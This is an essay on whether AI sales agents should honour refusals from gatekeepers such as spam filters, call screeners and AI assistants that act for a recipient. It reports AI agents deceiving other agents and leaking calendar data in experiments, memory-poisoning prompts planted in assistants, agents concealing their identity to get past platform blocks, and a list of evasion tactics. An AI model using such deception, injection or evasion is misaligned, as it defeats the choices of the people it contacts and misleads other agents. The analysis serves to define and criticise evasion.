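# Should an AI Agent Respect Another Agent's Gatekeeping on Behalf of Its User?

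## Sender agents, gatekeepers and the people behind them

A gatekeeper is any filter, screener or assistant that decides whether and how a message reaches a person. The most familiar kind is the spam filter, but newer ones answer the phone and question the caller, or read a person's mail and reply to it. Companies have also started to delegate the work of contacting people to software. A sender agent is an AI agent that contacts people to sell, persuade or request something for whoever deployed it. When a sender agent encounters a gatekeeper, the two programs can determine whether a company's message reaches a person, with no human watching on either side.

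Suppose Ana manages operations at a company, and an AI assistant screens her mail and calls. She has told it to put through colleagues, customers and anyone she already knows, and to decline meetings with suppliers she has never dealt with. A vendor of invoicing software tells its AI sales agent to book a half-hour meeting with her. The agent finds Ana's address and writes to her. Her assistant replies that she is not taking meetings with new suppliers.

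This exchange has four parties. The vendor is the sales agent's principal, meaning the person or organisation an agent acts for. The sales agent is the sender agent, and the assistant is the gatekeeper. Ana is the recipient, the person the vendor wants to reach, and also the assistant's principal. The vendor can instruct the sales agent and Ana can instruct the assistant, but neither can instruct the other's agent. Ana therefore has no direct say in how the sales agent responds to a refusal. That depends on the vendor's instructions and on how the company that built the underlying model trained it.

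### How gatekeepers decide

Before the vendor's email reaches Ana's assistant, it has to pass her mail provider's spam filter. Gmail's filter, about which Google has published a fair amount, relies on authentication, because a sender's reputation is of little use if anyone can send mail under that sender's name. Google's *Email sender guidelines* describe three methods. Under SPF, the owner of a domain (the part of an address after the @ sign) publishes a list of the servers that may send mail in its name. Under DKIM, messages carry the domain's signature, which the receiving server checks. Under DMARC, the domain that passes SPF or DKIM must match the one in the "From" line, which the reader sees, and the domain's owner publishes what receivers should do with mail that fails.

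Once the filter can identify a sender, it can track that sender's history. Domains and the IP addresses of sending servers build up reputations. Companies that share an IP address also share its reputation, so one careless sender hurts the rest. Content also affects filtering. Google's guidelines warn against hiding text with formatting and against starting a subject line with "Re:" when the message isn't a reply.

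In *Understanding Gmail's spam filters*, Kumaran (2022), the Google product manager responsible, writes that Gmail's machine-learning filters also learn from users, each time someone reports a message as spam or signals that they want a sender's mail. He says Gmail blocks more than 99.9 percent of spam, phishing and malware. That is Google's figure for its own product, and it doesn't count the messages Gmail blocked that recipients would have wanted. Google acknowledges in its guidelines that some legitimate mail is marked as spam.

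Spam complaints matter a great deal for a sales agent that writes to thousands of people. Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* defines a bulk sender as one that sends close to 5,000 or more messages to personal Gmail accounts within 24 hours. Such senders should keep user-reported spam below 0.1 percent and never let it reach 0.3 percent. Google has enforced its sender requirements more strictly since November 2025, with temporary and permanent rejections. A rejected message comes back with a code that gives the reason, but a message that lands in the spam folder returns no code. Every code in the FAQ concerns identity or transmission, such as a failed SPF check or an unencrypted connection, and none means that the recipient does not want the message.

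These requirements cover only personal Gmail accounts. If Ana's employer uses Google Workspace, Google's business service, for its mail, the vendor faces whatever filtering applies there instead. In either case, the filtering depends mostly on the sender's record with other people and very little on Ana. People could dispute whether a filter she never set up counts as her choice.

The sales agent might phone instead. Google's *Screen your calls before you answer them* describes how Call Screen works on the company's Pixel phones. Calls from numbers saved in Ana's contacts ring as usual. Among other calls, she can choose to screen suspected spam, possibly faked numbers and first-time callers. An automated voice answers the screened calls and asks who is calling and why. If the software classifies a call as spam, it hangs up. Otherwise the phone rings and shows Ana what the caller said. She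 can also screen a call by hand and choose the reply herself. One preset reply, used when reporting a call as spam, is a request to "remove this number from your mailing and contact list". Unlike hanging up, this request applies to all later calls.

Apple's *Manage unknown callers on iPhone* lists three settings for calls from unsaved numbers: let them ring, silence them and send them to voicemail, or ask for the reason before the phone rings. iPhone Life's *Stop Unknown Callers with Call Screening on iPhone* explains that with the third setting, the caller gives a name and a reason, and then the phone rings and displays a transcript. Ana then decides whether to refuse the call, whereas a Pixel's software can refuse it before she has looked. Callers may find it hard to tell the two systems apart.

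Screeners make mistakes too. Google warns that Call Screen will not always understand callers or transcribe them correctly. Apple turns screening off for 24 hours after the owner calls emergency services, presumably so that a dispatcher who calls back can get through.

An AI assistant like Ana's can go further and judge each message against what its user wants. *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness* (Chugh, Singh and colleagues, 2026) gives a detailed design for this. A "social harness" is software around an agent that governs its dealings with other people's agents, rather than with its own principal. The lowest of the design's five layers gives each agent a verifiable identity, so that Ana's assistant could confirm which company the sales agent acts for. The third layer, the personal firewall, does the gatekeeping.

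The firewall checks an incoming message twice. It first parses the message and tests its form against fixed protocols, schemas and trust policies, much as a network firewall inspects packets. A language model then checks the message's meaning in a context separate from the assistant's, which should make it harder for hostile text to steer the assistant. The model compares the message with the principal's policies, the sender's authority to make its claims, the existing trust between the parties, and the norms for the task. The vendor's well-formed meeting request would pass the first check but fail the second, because Ana's policy excludes new suppliers. An assistant that finds a violation may disregard the message, withdraw from the conversation, pursue its own goal by other means, report the sender to an institution that can impose consequences, or seek reparations.

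Chugh and colleagues arrived at this design after ordinary assistants did badly without it at a task close to Ana's. They had AI agents schedule half-hour meetings between a professor and students, each agent holding its own principal's calendar. Even when a student's agent and the professor's agent were both honest and running on GPT-5.4, they exchanged more than a hundred messages over a single meeting, because they kept thanking and acknowledging each other after they had booked it. Dishonest agents did more damage. When one agent falsely told another that a competing commitment had been cancelled, the other often rearranged its principal's calendar, sometimes while noting that nobody had verified the claim. In another test, students' agents asked about the professor's availability one weekday at a time, and in every run the professor's agent revealed free times and the names of events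 on the calendar.

The experiments were small, with ten runs per setting in the main comparison, and the design is a proposal; nobody has yet measured how much it would slow things down. The failures are still relevant to Ana. An assistant with calendar access and a disposition to be helpful is not necessarily a competent gatekeeper, and it may tell a sender something different from what Ana would have said.

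Finally, a preference signal is a standard machine-readable or registered statement of what a person does not want, such as an entry in a do-not-call register. It does not assess or block anything, so it has an effect only if the sender complies. One-click unsubscribe is an example. The sender puts a web address in the header of each marketing email, where readers do not normally see it. If the sender passes Gmail's checks, Gmail displays an unsubscribe button next to the sender's name. When Ana presses it, the sender's server receives a standard request, and the sender is supposed to take her off the list. Google recommends doing so within 48 hours, and a bulk sender that does not honour these requests loses access to Google's help with delivery problems.

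That mechanism doesn't prevent the next email. The sender also need only remove Ana from the mailing list behind that one message, so a vendor with several lists can comply and keep writing to her. Still, the sender receives an explicit statement from Ana herself. A spam filter, by contrast, can block the message, but the sender learns almost nothing from it about what she wants.

### How far both sides have automated

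Built-in call screening now comes with phones from Apple, Google and Samsung. Sentinel Colorado reported that Apple introduced it with iOS 26, which runs on the iPhone 11 and newer models. Google offers automatic screening on all Pixel phones in the US and manual screening on Pixels in ten countries. On some Galaxy devices with One UI 8.5 or later, Samsung's AI assistant can answer a call, ask the caller's reason and show the reply as text, according to Gangwar and AssembleDebug (2026) in *Samsung's Call Screening could soon get more accurate with cloud transcription*. iPhone owners have to turn screening on, and Google has described Call Screen as off by default, so the number of phones with the feature is a poor estimate of how many use it.

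Email filtering is close to universal by comparison. Gmail alone has more than 3 billion users (Munis, 2026, *Google takes first steps toward an AI product*). On top of its spam filter, Google has begun to add AI Inbox, a briefing that picks out to-dos and important messages and "filters out the clutter" (Google, *Gmail is entering the Gemini era*). Android Authority (2026) found in a hands-on test that it draws only on Gmail's Primary tab, so mail that Gmail has sorted under Promotions or Social never appears in it. The vendor's email could reach Ana's account without being rejected and still never come to her attention. In October 2026, Google began to extend the feature to Workspace customers, for English-speaking users in the US (Mehta, 2026, *More Gmail users can now use Gemini to skim through work emails*). AI Inbox sorts mail but does not turn senders away, so Ana's assistant goes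 a step further by writing back to decline.

On the sending side, several consumer assistants now place phone calls. *Meta brings Pixel-like Call for Me features to Muse for $20/month* (Keverenge, 2026) surveyed them in November. Meta's Muse calls US businesses for paying subscribers, for example to make a reservation or deal with a cable company. Google's Gemini makes similar calls for owners of eligible Pixel phones in the US. Anthropic's Claude can call through third-party connectors, and the startup Instinct sells calling as part of a concierge service. Grok Bot also calls private individuals if they have consented. A Ukrainian report, *Muse тепер може здійснювати дзвінки до компаній США* (Сизов, 2026), puts Muse's users at more than 10 million by October, though only subscribers can have it make calls.

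These products mostly call businesses that want customers to ring them, which is very different from cold-calling Ana. Even so, at least one gave businesses a way to refuse calls from AI specifically. *Google's New 'Ask for Me' Search Feature Uses AI to Make Calls* (2025) reported that when Google began testing an earlier calling feature with auto shops and nail salons, the software announced at the start of each call that it was an AI, and businesses could opt out.

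The vendor's agent is a different kind of product, an AI sales agent. According to The Next Web's *AI is turning B2B outreach into a tragedy of the commons*, such an agent researches a company, looks for a sign that it might buy, writes a personalised email, schedules follow-ups, evaluates the response, and passes a promising lead to a human salesperson. Microsoft and HubSpot, two large suppliers of sales software, both market such agents. Meta's Business Agent is more widely used, by more than one million businesses on WhatsApp and Messenger according to WhatsApp Business, but it answers customers who write in, so its use is evidence about automated replies, not cold outreach.

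Nobody seems to have a good independent count of how much outreach AI agents send. The available numbers come largely from firms that sell outreach. The Next Web's article, written from inside one such firm, Belkins, reports an average reply rate of 0.45 percent for more than 7.5 million cold emails sent in 2025. The rate fell from 0.50 percent in the first half of the year to 0.40 percent in the second, though the article cautions that this does not prove AI caused the decline. If the average is roughly right, a vendor needs about 220 emails for each reply, and an agent that makes emails nearly free gives the vendor a reason to send more. Mail providers then tighten their filters. Both sides have reason to keep automating, and as they do, sales agents will meet more gatekeepers.

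### What the sender agent should do after a "no"

Whether the vendor may write to Ana uninvited is a separate question. Google's guidelines tell senders not to email people who did not sign up, while The Next Web's article defends some cold outreach on the grounds that buyers benefit from learning about products they did not know existed. Even if cold email is acceptable, the sales agent still has to decide how to respond to the refusal it has received.

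The same choice can arise when the contact was plainly welcome. For example, Ana might have asked the vendor for a price through a web form last week, but her assistant has no record of the request and rejects the vendor's reply. The refusal is probably a false block, but the sales agent still has to decide whether to accept it.

The agent could stop. It could appeal by openly asking for reconsideration, either from the assistant or through a channel Ana provides for appeals. Or it could turn to evasion, getting the message to Ana by defeating or bypassing the assistant's judgement without meeting the assistant's conditions. Distinguishing a persuasive appeal from evasion takes some care. All of this assumes the agent knows it has been refused, but it often can't tell when its email has gone to a spam folder.

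The question is whether a sender agent should treat a gatekeeper's refusal as the recipient's own or as an obstacle to get past. It arises when the agent knows, or has good reason to believe, that a gatekeeper acting or claiming to act for the recipient has refused its message.

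## When a gatekeeper speaks for the person behind it

When Ana's assistant declines the vendor's meeting request, Ana has said nothing, and she may never learn that the vendor wrote. The refusal can still be hers, much as a contract her lawyer signs for her can be. A delegated refusal is a "no" that a gatekeeper gives with authority from the recipient. Ana must have given the assistant the power to refuse, and the particular refusal must fall within that power. Her instruction to decline meetings with suppliers she has never dealt with covers the vendor's request, but not a reply to a price enquiry she sent herself.

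The sales agent can have two reasons to take such a refusal seriously. The first is authority, because Ana chose the assistant to make this decision and it has made it. The second is evidence, because the assistant has some information about what Ana wants, so its refusal suggests how she would have answered. The two reasons usually support the same conclusion, but either can be strong while the other is weak.

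### The refusal as evidence

Bayes' rule gives the strength of the clue. In its odds form, it multiplies the odds that Ana wanted the message, as they stood before the block, by a likelihood ratio:

odds(wanted, given a block) = odds(wanted) × P(block | wanted) ÷ P(block | unwanted)

Suppose, for illustration, that a filter blocks 95 percent of the messages people don't want and 1 percent of those they do. The likelihood ratio is 0.01 ÷ 0.95, or 1/95, so a block cuts the odds that the recipient wanted the message by a factor of 95.

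Now suppose recipients want 2 percent of cold pitches. Out of 100,000 pitches, they want 2,000, and the filter blocks 20 of those. It also blocks 93,100 of the 98,000 they don't want. Only 20 of the 93,120 blocked pitches were wanted, or about 1 in 4,700, so a vendor that treats each block as a probable mistake is almost always wrong.

People might want 90 percent of the mail from some senders, such as a clinic confirming appointments. Of the clinic's 100,000 messages, the same filter blocks 900 wanted ones and 9,500 unwanted ones, so about 9 percent of the blocked messages were wanted. The filter is as accurate as before, but it blocks more wanted messages because the clinic sends more of them. Even so, most of the blocked messages were unwanted. Recipients would have to want about 99 percent of a sender's mail before a message blocked by this filter was more likely wanted than not.

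If a cruder filter blocks only 60 percent of unwanted mail and as much as 10 percent of wanted mail, the ratio is 1/6. The chance that a blocked cold pitch was wanted is still only about 1 in 295, but 60 percent of the clinic's blocked messages are now wanted.

A sender rarely knows these rates. Google's figure for Gmail, for instance, leaves out wanted mail. The sender also has to estimate how many people want its messages, and a vendor has an incentive to guess high.

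The calculation also assumes that the sender has not adapted to the filter. If the sales agent rewrites its pitch until some version passes, the fact that it passed is no longer good evidence that Ana wants it.

### The refusal as authority

*Guardian Angels* (Branwen, 2026), a proposal for highly personalised AI assistants, describes a case in which a gatekeeper had strong authority but the evidence of it was weak. Gwern Branwen tried to phone his great-aunt to ask whether he could use her driveway during a long trip, but her voicemail was full every time. Eventually he phoned her daughter, who explained that this was deliberate. There were so many phone scams that the great-aunt no longer trusted herself to handle her own calls, so she screened everything through her daughter.

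Branwen couldn't tell from the full voicemail whether his great-aunt wanted to hear from him, since it stopped relatives and scammers alike. Her arrangement still deserved respect. She had made it because she doubted her own judgement on the phone, and a caller who found a way to reach her directly would have taken away that protection, even if he was honest and she was pleased to hear from him. Branwen got his question through by going to the person she had appointed.

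A party can also have good evidence of what someone wants without having the authority to decide for them. Suppose the vendor trained a model on everything Ana has published, and the model correctly predicted that she would enjoy the meeting. Even if that prediction were better than any her own assistant could make, it would not entitle the vendor to overrule the assistant, because Ana never appointed the vendor's model to decide anything.

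The sales agent should give way even when it has good grounds to think the assistant is wrong, partly because Ana chose a rule rather than deciding on each pitch separately. A rule against new suppliers will occasionally make her miss a useful product, such as the one pitch in 4,700 that she would have wanted, and she may accept that to avoid dealing with hundreds of pitches. The vendor is also an interested party. If a refusal bound only the senders who agreed with it, every vendor would act on its own estimate of what Ana wants, and the assistant would protect her only from vendors that doubted their own product.

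*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos et al., 2026) compares AI agents with the surrogates who make medical decisions for patients who cannot. A surrogate carries the patient's authority, so blocking the surrogate blocks the patient. The same reasoning counts against going around the surrogate. The comparison is loose because Ana, unlike many such patients, can answer for herself, though she delegated to avoid being asked.

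This authority has limits. Pattison and colleagues point to agency law, the body of rules about people who act for others, which marks where a delegate oversteps what the principal authorised. An assistant told to decline new suppliers has no authority to turn away Ana's doctor. A sender can't read the assistant's instructions and usually has only the assistant's word that Ana gave them. What the sender may do if it suspects a false block is a separate question.

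### How closely a gatekeeper is tied to the person

Ana's assistant is an easy case because she told it what to do. Most gatekeepers have a looser connection to the people behind them. The table lists gatekeepers from the closest connection to the loosest.

| Gatekeeper | What Ana did | Whose authority a refusal carries | What it shows about Ana's wishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant that emulates her | Appointed it and answers its questions | Hers | A great deal, if the emulation is accurate |
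| Assistant with an explicit instruction | Stated the rule | Hers, within the rule | Her general policy, but less about any one message |
| Call screener she switched on | Chose the tool, not its individual decisions | Hers, in broad terms | Depends on the tool's error rates |
| Spam filter left on by default | Left a setting alone | Hers only by acquiescence | Something, mostly by way of other people's complaints |
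| Employer's filter | Accepted the job | The employer's | Little |
| Platform's own barrier | Accepted the terms of use | The platform's | Often nothing |

The assistant in the top row is Branwen's proposed "guardian angel", a language model trained on all the available data about its user, such as emails and chat logs, until it can predict what that person would say. It would screen all messages for its user. When unsure, it would ask the user and then train on the answer so that it wouldn't have to ask again. Branwen suggests running several separately trained versions of the model and asking the user when they disagree. The questions should become rarer over time, down to a few hard ones a day, but on this view an assistant that never asks is not trustworthy.

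Branwen also expects such a model to resist manipulation better than an ordinary chatbot, which follows instructions from almost anyone. A model with one user's settled identity would read an incoming message as a person reads a phishing email, without treating it as a command. This is still a conjecture. Branwen has founded a startup to develop the idea, and in summer 2026 he was still exploring a first prototype, to be trained on his own writing.

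If an emulator of Ana worked, its refusal would come very close to her own answer. But a plain instruction may carry more authority, because Ana chose the words "no new suppliers", whereas an emulator may infer a refusal that she has never expressed and that would surprise her.

Ana's employer runs the mail system and can filter out salespeople even if Ana wants to hear from them. The employer's right to do this gives the vendor a reason to respect the filter, whatever Ana wants. If Ana later meets the vendor at a trade fair and asks for a brochure, the earlier block is no reason to doubt that she wants one.

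A platform's rules are tied even less closely to the user's own wishes. When a social network limits messages from strangers, the limit may protect Ana, the network's sales of paid messages, or both, and a sender can't tell which from the limit alone.

### Do Not Track and the trouble with defaults

People have argued before about cases like those in the middle of the table. One example is Do Not Track, a preference signal for web browsing. A browser with the setting on added a short header to each request, asking sites not to track the user.

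The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, started work on a standard for the Do Not Track signal in 2011. The resulting specification, *Tracking Preference Expression*, required the signal to reflect the user's own preference and not the choice of a vendor, an institution or a network. Browsers were to express no preference by default unless choosing a particular browser itself implied one. That might be true of a browser that people pick for its privacy, but not of a general-purpose browser.

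In mid-2012 Microsoft announced that Internet Explorer 10 would send the signal by default. It then added the choice to Windows 8 set-up, where people who accepted the "express" settings got Do Not Track and people who customised their settings could turn it off. Roy Fielding, an editor of the W3C specification, wrote a change to the configuration of Apache, a widely used web server, that made it discard the signal from Internet Explorer 10. Yahoo said it would ignore the browser's default signal, and the Digital Advertising Alliance, an industry body, told companies that its code did not require them to honour signals set by browser makers.

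The objectors had a point about evidence. If a browser sends the same signal for everyone, a site can't learn from it whether a particular user minds being tracked. But the site might already have had reason to think that most people would rather not be tracked, and an uninformative signal was no excuse to track them. Ignoring every signal from Internet Explorer 10 also meant ignoring the users who had read the set-up screen and agreed with it.

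The default can't fully explain the failure either, because most sites also ignored the signal from browsers whose users had turned it on themselves. Microsoft dropped the default in 2015, and the W3C closed its working group in January 2019 after too few companies had adopted the standard.

Global Privacy Control, which a group of browser makers, publishers and researchers launched in 2020, adopted the idea but narrowed the request to not selling or sharing the person's data. Unlike its predecessor, it has legal force in some American states. In 2022 the cosmetics retailer Sephora agreed to pay $1.2 million to settle allegations by California's attorney general, including that it had failed to honour the signal.

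The argument about defaults continued under the new name. Brave and DuckDuckGo, which promote their browsers on privacy, send the signal by default, while Firefox offers it as a setting. Colorado's privacy rules make nearly the same distinction as the old W3C specification. A signal that is on by default in a pre-installed browser does not count as the consumer's choice, but adopting a separate tool marketed as a way to opt out does, even if the person never changes a setting.

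That distinction also makes sense for gatekeepers. If Ana installs an app because it promises to turn away salespeople, its refusals count as hers even though she never changed a setting. A spam filter that came with her account carries less of her authority, but that doesn't entitle a vendor to disregard it. Unlike Internet Explorer 10's signal, the filter treats wanted and unwanted mail differently, so its refusals are evidence of what she wants, and she probably didn't want the vendor's pitch anyway.

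### When Ana's own agent is the one shut out

A website can also block Ana's own agent. Suppose she tells a shopping agent to buy printer paper, and the store shuts it out. Pattison and colleagues defend three principles in their proposal for such cases.

Pattison and colleagues' delegation principle creates a strong presumption that people who may use a service themselves may also use it through an authenticated agent, because the agent only exercises a right its user already has. They argue that a site shouldn't make access depend on which browser a visitor prefers, and that an agent, like a browser, is a means of visiting.

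Sites often forbid customers to lend an account to a friend, but Pattison and colleagues argue that letting an AI agent use it is different. The friend gets something he would otherwise have had to pay for, while the agent gains nothing from the visit and was never a potential customer. That is true of the agent, but less clearly of the company that built it, which may earn money from each subscriber. Pattison and colleagues do rule out the most obvious abuse, in which an agent collects training data for its developer while running errands for its user, because this goes beyond what the user delegated.

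Platforms should disclose which agents they block and why, and agents should identify themselves and the people who authorised them. Where a human visitor could stay anonymous, the agent may show that someone has authorised it without naming that person. Without identification, a site cannot tell Ana's shopping agent from a scraper collecting data to train a model. Pattison and colleagues cite an estimate that such scrapers produced up to 32 times as much traffic in 2025 as agents acting for users.

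Proportional restriction limits what platforms may block. A restriction must respond to a concrete risk, supported by actual incidents or safety testing. It must suit its aim, there must be no milder way to achieve that aim, and its drawbacks must not outweigh its benefits. Server load, fraud and the privacy of third parties can justify a restriction. In exceptional cases, the wish to reserve a space, such as a support group, for humans can too. Locking in customers' data or protecting a competitive position probably can't. Pattison and colleagues think that protecting advertising revenue may not justify a restriction either, since the law already lets people use ad blockers.

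The principles would allow some barriers to remain. In March 2026, Wikipedia volunteers noticed an AI agent called TomWikiAssist editing and creating articles. When they flagged it, it identified itself as an AI, and they banned it. Pattison and colleagues consider the ban fully compatible with their principles, because hundreds of such agents could overwhelm the volunteers who review pages.

*Towards an Agent-First Web* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar position. Under its "agent-as-human-proxy" principle, an agent owes for content what the person it represents would owe. The paper also argues that an agent acting for a human should inherit that human's access rights. Sites would limit how fast agents make requests instead of blocking them, and agents would state in each request who they are, whom they represent and what they intend to do.

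Both proposals help explain why it is consistent to obey Ana's assistant and contest the store's barrier, though neither was written with her assistant in mind. Ana is entitled to choose whom she meets, which she does through her assistant, and to shop at the store, which she does through her shopping agent. A sales agent that bypasses the assistant and a store that blocks the shopping agent both interfere with something Ana was free to do and chose to delegate.

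Ana's assistant can turn away the vendor's sales agent because a proxy has only the rights of its principal, and the vendor has no right to a meeting with Ana. The vendor might answer that its agent is a proxy too, so the assistant is turning away the vendor itself. That is correct, but a human salesperson would have had to accept the same refusal.

Ana also doesn't need to show that her refusal is proportionate. Pattison and colleagues impose that test on private actors who exercise power over what others may lawfully do, and Ana is only declining to give a stranger half an hour. The test becomes relevant if the company behind her gatekeeper starts using the gatekeeper for the company's own purposes, for instance to hide messages from competitors. Those refusals would appear to come from Ana but would serve the company.

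The store has a better reply than the vendor. It can say that it owns its servers, that it too may choose whom it deals with, and that its barrier is its gatekeeper. Pattison and colleagues respond that the law has long protected tools that stand between a site and its user, such as screen readers, and that platforms that present themselves as open and neutral should not dictate how people reach them. They concede that American law imposes no general duty to aid rivals, and they are arguing for new rules. The store's reply seems strongest for a small site that few people depend on, and weakest for a dominant marketplace that blocks outside agents while offering its own.

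### Amazon v. Perplexity

That dispute has reached the courts. Perplexity, an AI company, makes a browser called Comet with an optional assistant that can shop for its user. According to *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* (2026), an opinion from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products were not allowed to use its store. Amazon repeated this after the launch, and sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal anti-hacking law, and a similar California law.

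Much of the dispute was about disclosure. Browsers send websites a short description of themselves, called the user-agent string. Perplexity chose not to use a string that would reveal when the assistant was active. Such a string would have let Amazon block the assistant. The companies also disagree about whether Perplexity knowingly altered the string after Amazon first identified and blocked the assistant.

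On 9 March 2026 the trial judge sided with Amazon. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), the order barred Perplexity from using AI agents to access Amazon's systems and told it to destroy the data they had collected. Perplexity argued that Amazon was trying to suppress a competing product that undermines its advertising and upselling. If that were Amazon's real motive, the block would fail the proportionality test, but the appeal depended on a different issue.

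The Ninth Circuit suspended the order during the appeal and vacated it on 4 August. Its reasoning depended on how Comet works. The browser runs on the user's computer and requests pages from Amazon. The assistant takes screenshots and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the site but never communicate directly with Amazon's servers. The court held that, on those facts, the user "accesses" Amazon, with the assistant as a tool. The judges also noted that Amazon's reading of the law might expose ordinary users to criminal liability for helping Perplexity, and that courts must resolve ambiguities in a criminal statute in the defendant's favour.

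This resembles the delegation principle, since it treats the agent's visit as the user's. But the court decided only what "access" means in two statutes, on the evidence before it, and didn't hold that Ana has a right to send an agent to Amazon. It said Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service, and it left open whether Perplexity might be liable in other ways, including in tort.

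An older case discussed in the opinion is closer to the sales agent's situation. Power Ventures ran a service that combined people's social media contacts on one page. It ran a promotion that rewarded users for inviting others and caused messages to go to their friends through Facebook. In 2016 the Ninth Circuit held Power liable for continuing after Facebook sent a cease-and-desist letter. Power's users had agreed to share the promotion, but their friends had not asked to receive it. The trial judge relied on this case against Perplexity. The appeals court distinguished it, partly because the earlier decision assumed without discussion that Power accessed Facebook's computers.

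Neither company fully meets the principles of Pattison and colleagues. Amazon would have to justify its block by a concrete risk, and the appeals court found its evidence of harm weak. Perplexity would have had to let its assistant identify itself. Doing so puts an agent at a disadvantage while platforms may still block any agent they recognise, which is presumably why Pattison and colleagues want the duties to apply to both sides. Perplexity could still have contested the block openly, by arguing for access in public and in court.

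Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI* reports that Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit in August to reconsider that month's ruling and called Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless". The court refused on 10 September, leaving the ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026) reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September. In it, Amazon relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that evidence from Perplexity's own servers contradicted.

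Amazon had begun blocking Meta's assistant Muse the evening before. Meta had declined a request to remove Amazon from the product. According to Constantin, Amazon says Muse does not identify itself while browsing and appears to store customers' login details, but Meta says Muse cannot see passwords. An Amazon spokesperson said that shopping agents should "operate openly and respect service provider decisions" about whether to take part. Pattison and colleagues would agree that agents should operate openly, but not that the store's decision settles whether Ana may send one.

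## The difference between persuading a gatekeeper and evading it

After Ana's assistant declines, the vendor's agent might reply that its software fixes a billing problem her company has complained about in public. Or it might write again from an address the assistant doesn't recognise. The reply is persuasion, because the assistant can judge it on its merits. Using a new address helps only if the assistant doesn't realise it has just refused the same sender. That defeats the assistant's judgement, so it is evasion. In less obvious cases, it is harder to tell whether a tactic defeats the assistant's judgement.

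### The disclosure test

One test is whether the tactic would still work if the gatekeeper and Ana knew what the sender was doing and why. An honest argument passes. If the assistant learned that the agent had raised the billing problem to get a meeting, the argument would work just as well, because anyone would expect that of a sales agent. A subject line that starts with "Re:" to fake an earlier conversation fails, because it works only if the assistant believes there was one.

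The test adapts an idea from the philosophy of manipulation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) surveys. In 2005, Alan Strudler described manipulation as changing someone's behaviour through a chain of events that works "only because the person is unaware of that chain". Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum similarly define it as hidden influence. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that researchers still disagree about how to separate harmful manipulation from legitimate influence. Gatekeepers are a somewhat easier case, since they usually have conditions that a message either meets or doesn't.

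A spam filter can't understand why a sender did something, so the test for simple filters is what the people who run them would want them to do if they knew the reason. An assistant with a security flaw might obey a planted instruction even after being warned about it. The test therefore has to assume a gatekeeper that understands the tactic and can act on that understanding.

Some experimental evidence suggests that concealment makes a difference. Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Inter-Agent Influence*, had pairs of AI agents negotiate a meeting time for their users. When one agent was told to negotiate fairly, it got its preferred slot in 2.7 percent of runs. When told to persuade, it got the slot in 36.3 percent, but a similar share of negotiations ended with no meeting. When told to deceive, it got the slot in 69.7 percent, and only 13.4 percent ended with no meeting. In the study's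 other settings, agents that rejected a request after a threat usually named the threat and set it aside. False claims often swayed them, because an agent can't discount a lie it has no way to check.

Persuasion also turned easily into deception in those settings. Smith and colleagues told some agents to persuade without making anything up, but 57 percent of those agents' conversations still contained a false claim.

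The disclosure test misses some cases. A teenager who nags a parent for a phone hides nothing, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, and nagging still works. Ana might likewise agree to a meeting after the twentieth request, even though she knows what the vendor is doing. The test also gives an odd result when a message bypasses the gatekeeper. A letter to Ana's home would reach her even if her assistant knew about it.

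### Two simpler rules

An agent can evade a gatekeeper without deceiving anyone. A rule that forbade only deception would be easier to apply, but it would miss such cases. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes an AI assistant, Doug, that refused to arrange a meeting with a man named Andy but revealed Andy's private email address in the process. Suppose Ana's assistant made the same mistake, and the vendor's agent then wrote to her private address under its own name and mentioned the refusal. The agent would not have lied, but it would have used the assistant's mistake to get around the assistant's decision.

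A rule against any contact after a refusal would forbid that email, but it would also forbid reasonable messages. If Ana had asked the vendor for a price and her assistant rejected the reply, the vendor couldn't ask the assistant to check for her enquiry. If Ana had set up an address for appeals, nobody could use it. The rule is also too lenient, because it applies only after a refusal. A sender that got past the gatekeeper by deceiving it in its first message would never be refused, so it wouldn't break the rule.

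A better definition keeps the disclosure test and adds what it misses. A sender agent evades a gatekeeper when it tries to get a message through in any of these ways:

- **Concealment:** the tactic would fail if the gatekeeper understood it and could respond.
- **Bypass:** the agent takes a route the gatekeeper doesn't cover, in order to escape a refusal or avoid receiving one.
- **Pressure:** the agent makes it costly or tiresome to keep refusing, without offering a new reason to accept.

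Using a channel that the recipient provides for appeals is not evasion. A failed attempt to evade the gatekeeper still counts as evasion, because the agent behaved the same way as if it had succeeded. The definition leaves open whether evasion is ever justified.

| Conduct | Is it evasion? |
|---|---|
| Stating a true case to the gatekeeper | No. The gatekeeper can weigh it |
| Meeting published conditions | No, if the message meets their substance and not just their wording |
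| Appealing | No. The gatekeeper or Ana decides again, knowing about the refusal |
| Selective disclosure | Only if it misleads the gatekeeper about something its conditions depend on |
| Misstating identity or purpose | Yes, by concealment |
| Showing the gatekeeper one thing and the person another | Yes, by concealment, unless the two versions match in substance |
| Planting instructions for the assistant | Yes, by concealment |
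| Switching number or channel after a refusal | Yes, by concealment if the switch hides who is calling, otherwise by bypass |
| Repeating a refused request | Yes, usually by pressure, unless something relevant has changed |

### Deceiving the assistant

Microsoft's security researchers reported in February 2026 that companies were planting instructions in people's AI assistants, a technique Microsoft calls AI recommendation poisoning. Some websites have a "Summarize with AI" button that opens the visitor's assistant and asks it to summarise the page. Some of these buttons also sent an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first. In 60 days of reviewing links in email traffic, the researchers found over 50 such prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries. All the companies were real businesses, including one that sold security products.

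The figures count attempts, and success varied between assistants and over time. In several cases, Microsoft could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier.

One of the prompts advertised a sales platform whose AI agents write emails and book meetings. If Ana had pressed that company's button, her assistant might have stored the company's praise of itself alongside her preferences. Weeks later, an honest email from one of the company's sales agents could be enough to get a meeting. A rule about contact after a refusal wouldn't cover this, since the company would have influenced the assistant before the assistant had anything to refuse. But the disclosure test still applies, because Ana would delete the entry if she knew where it came from.

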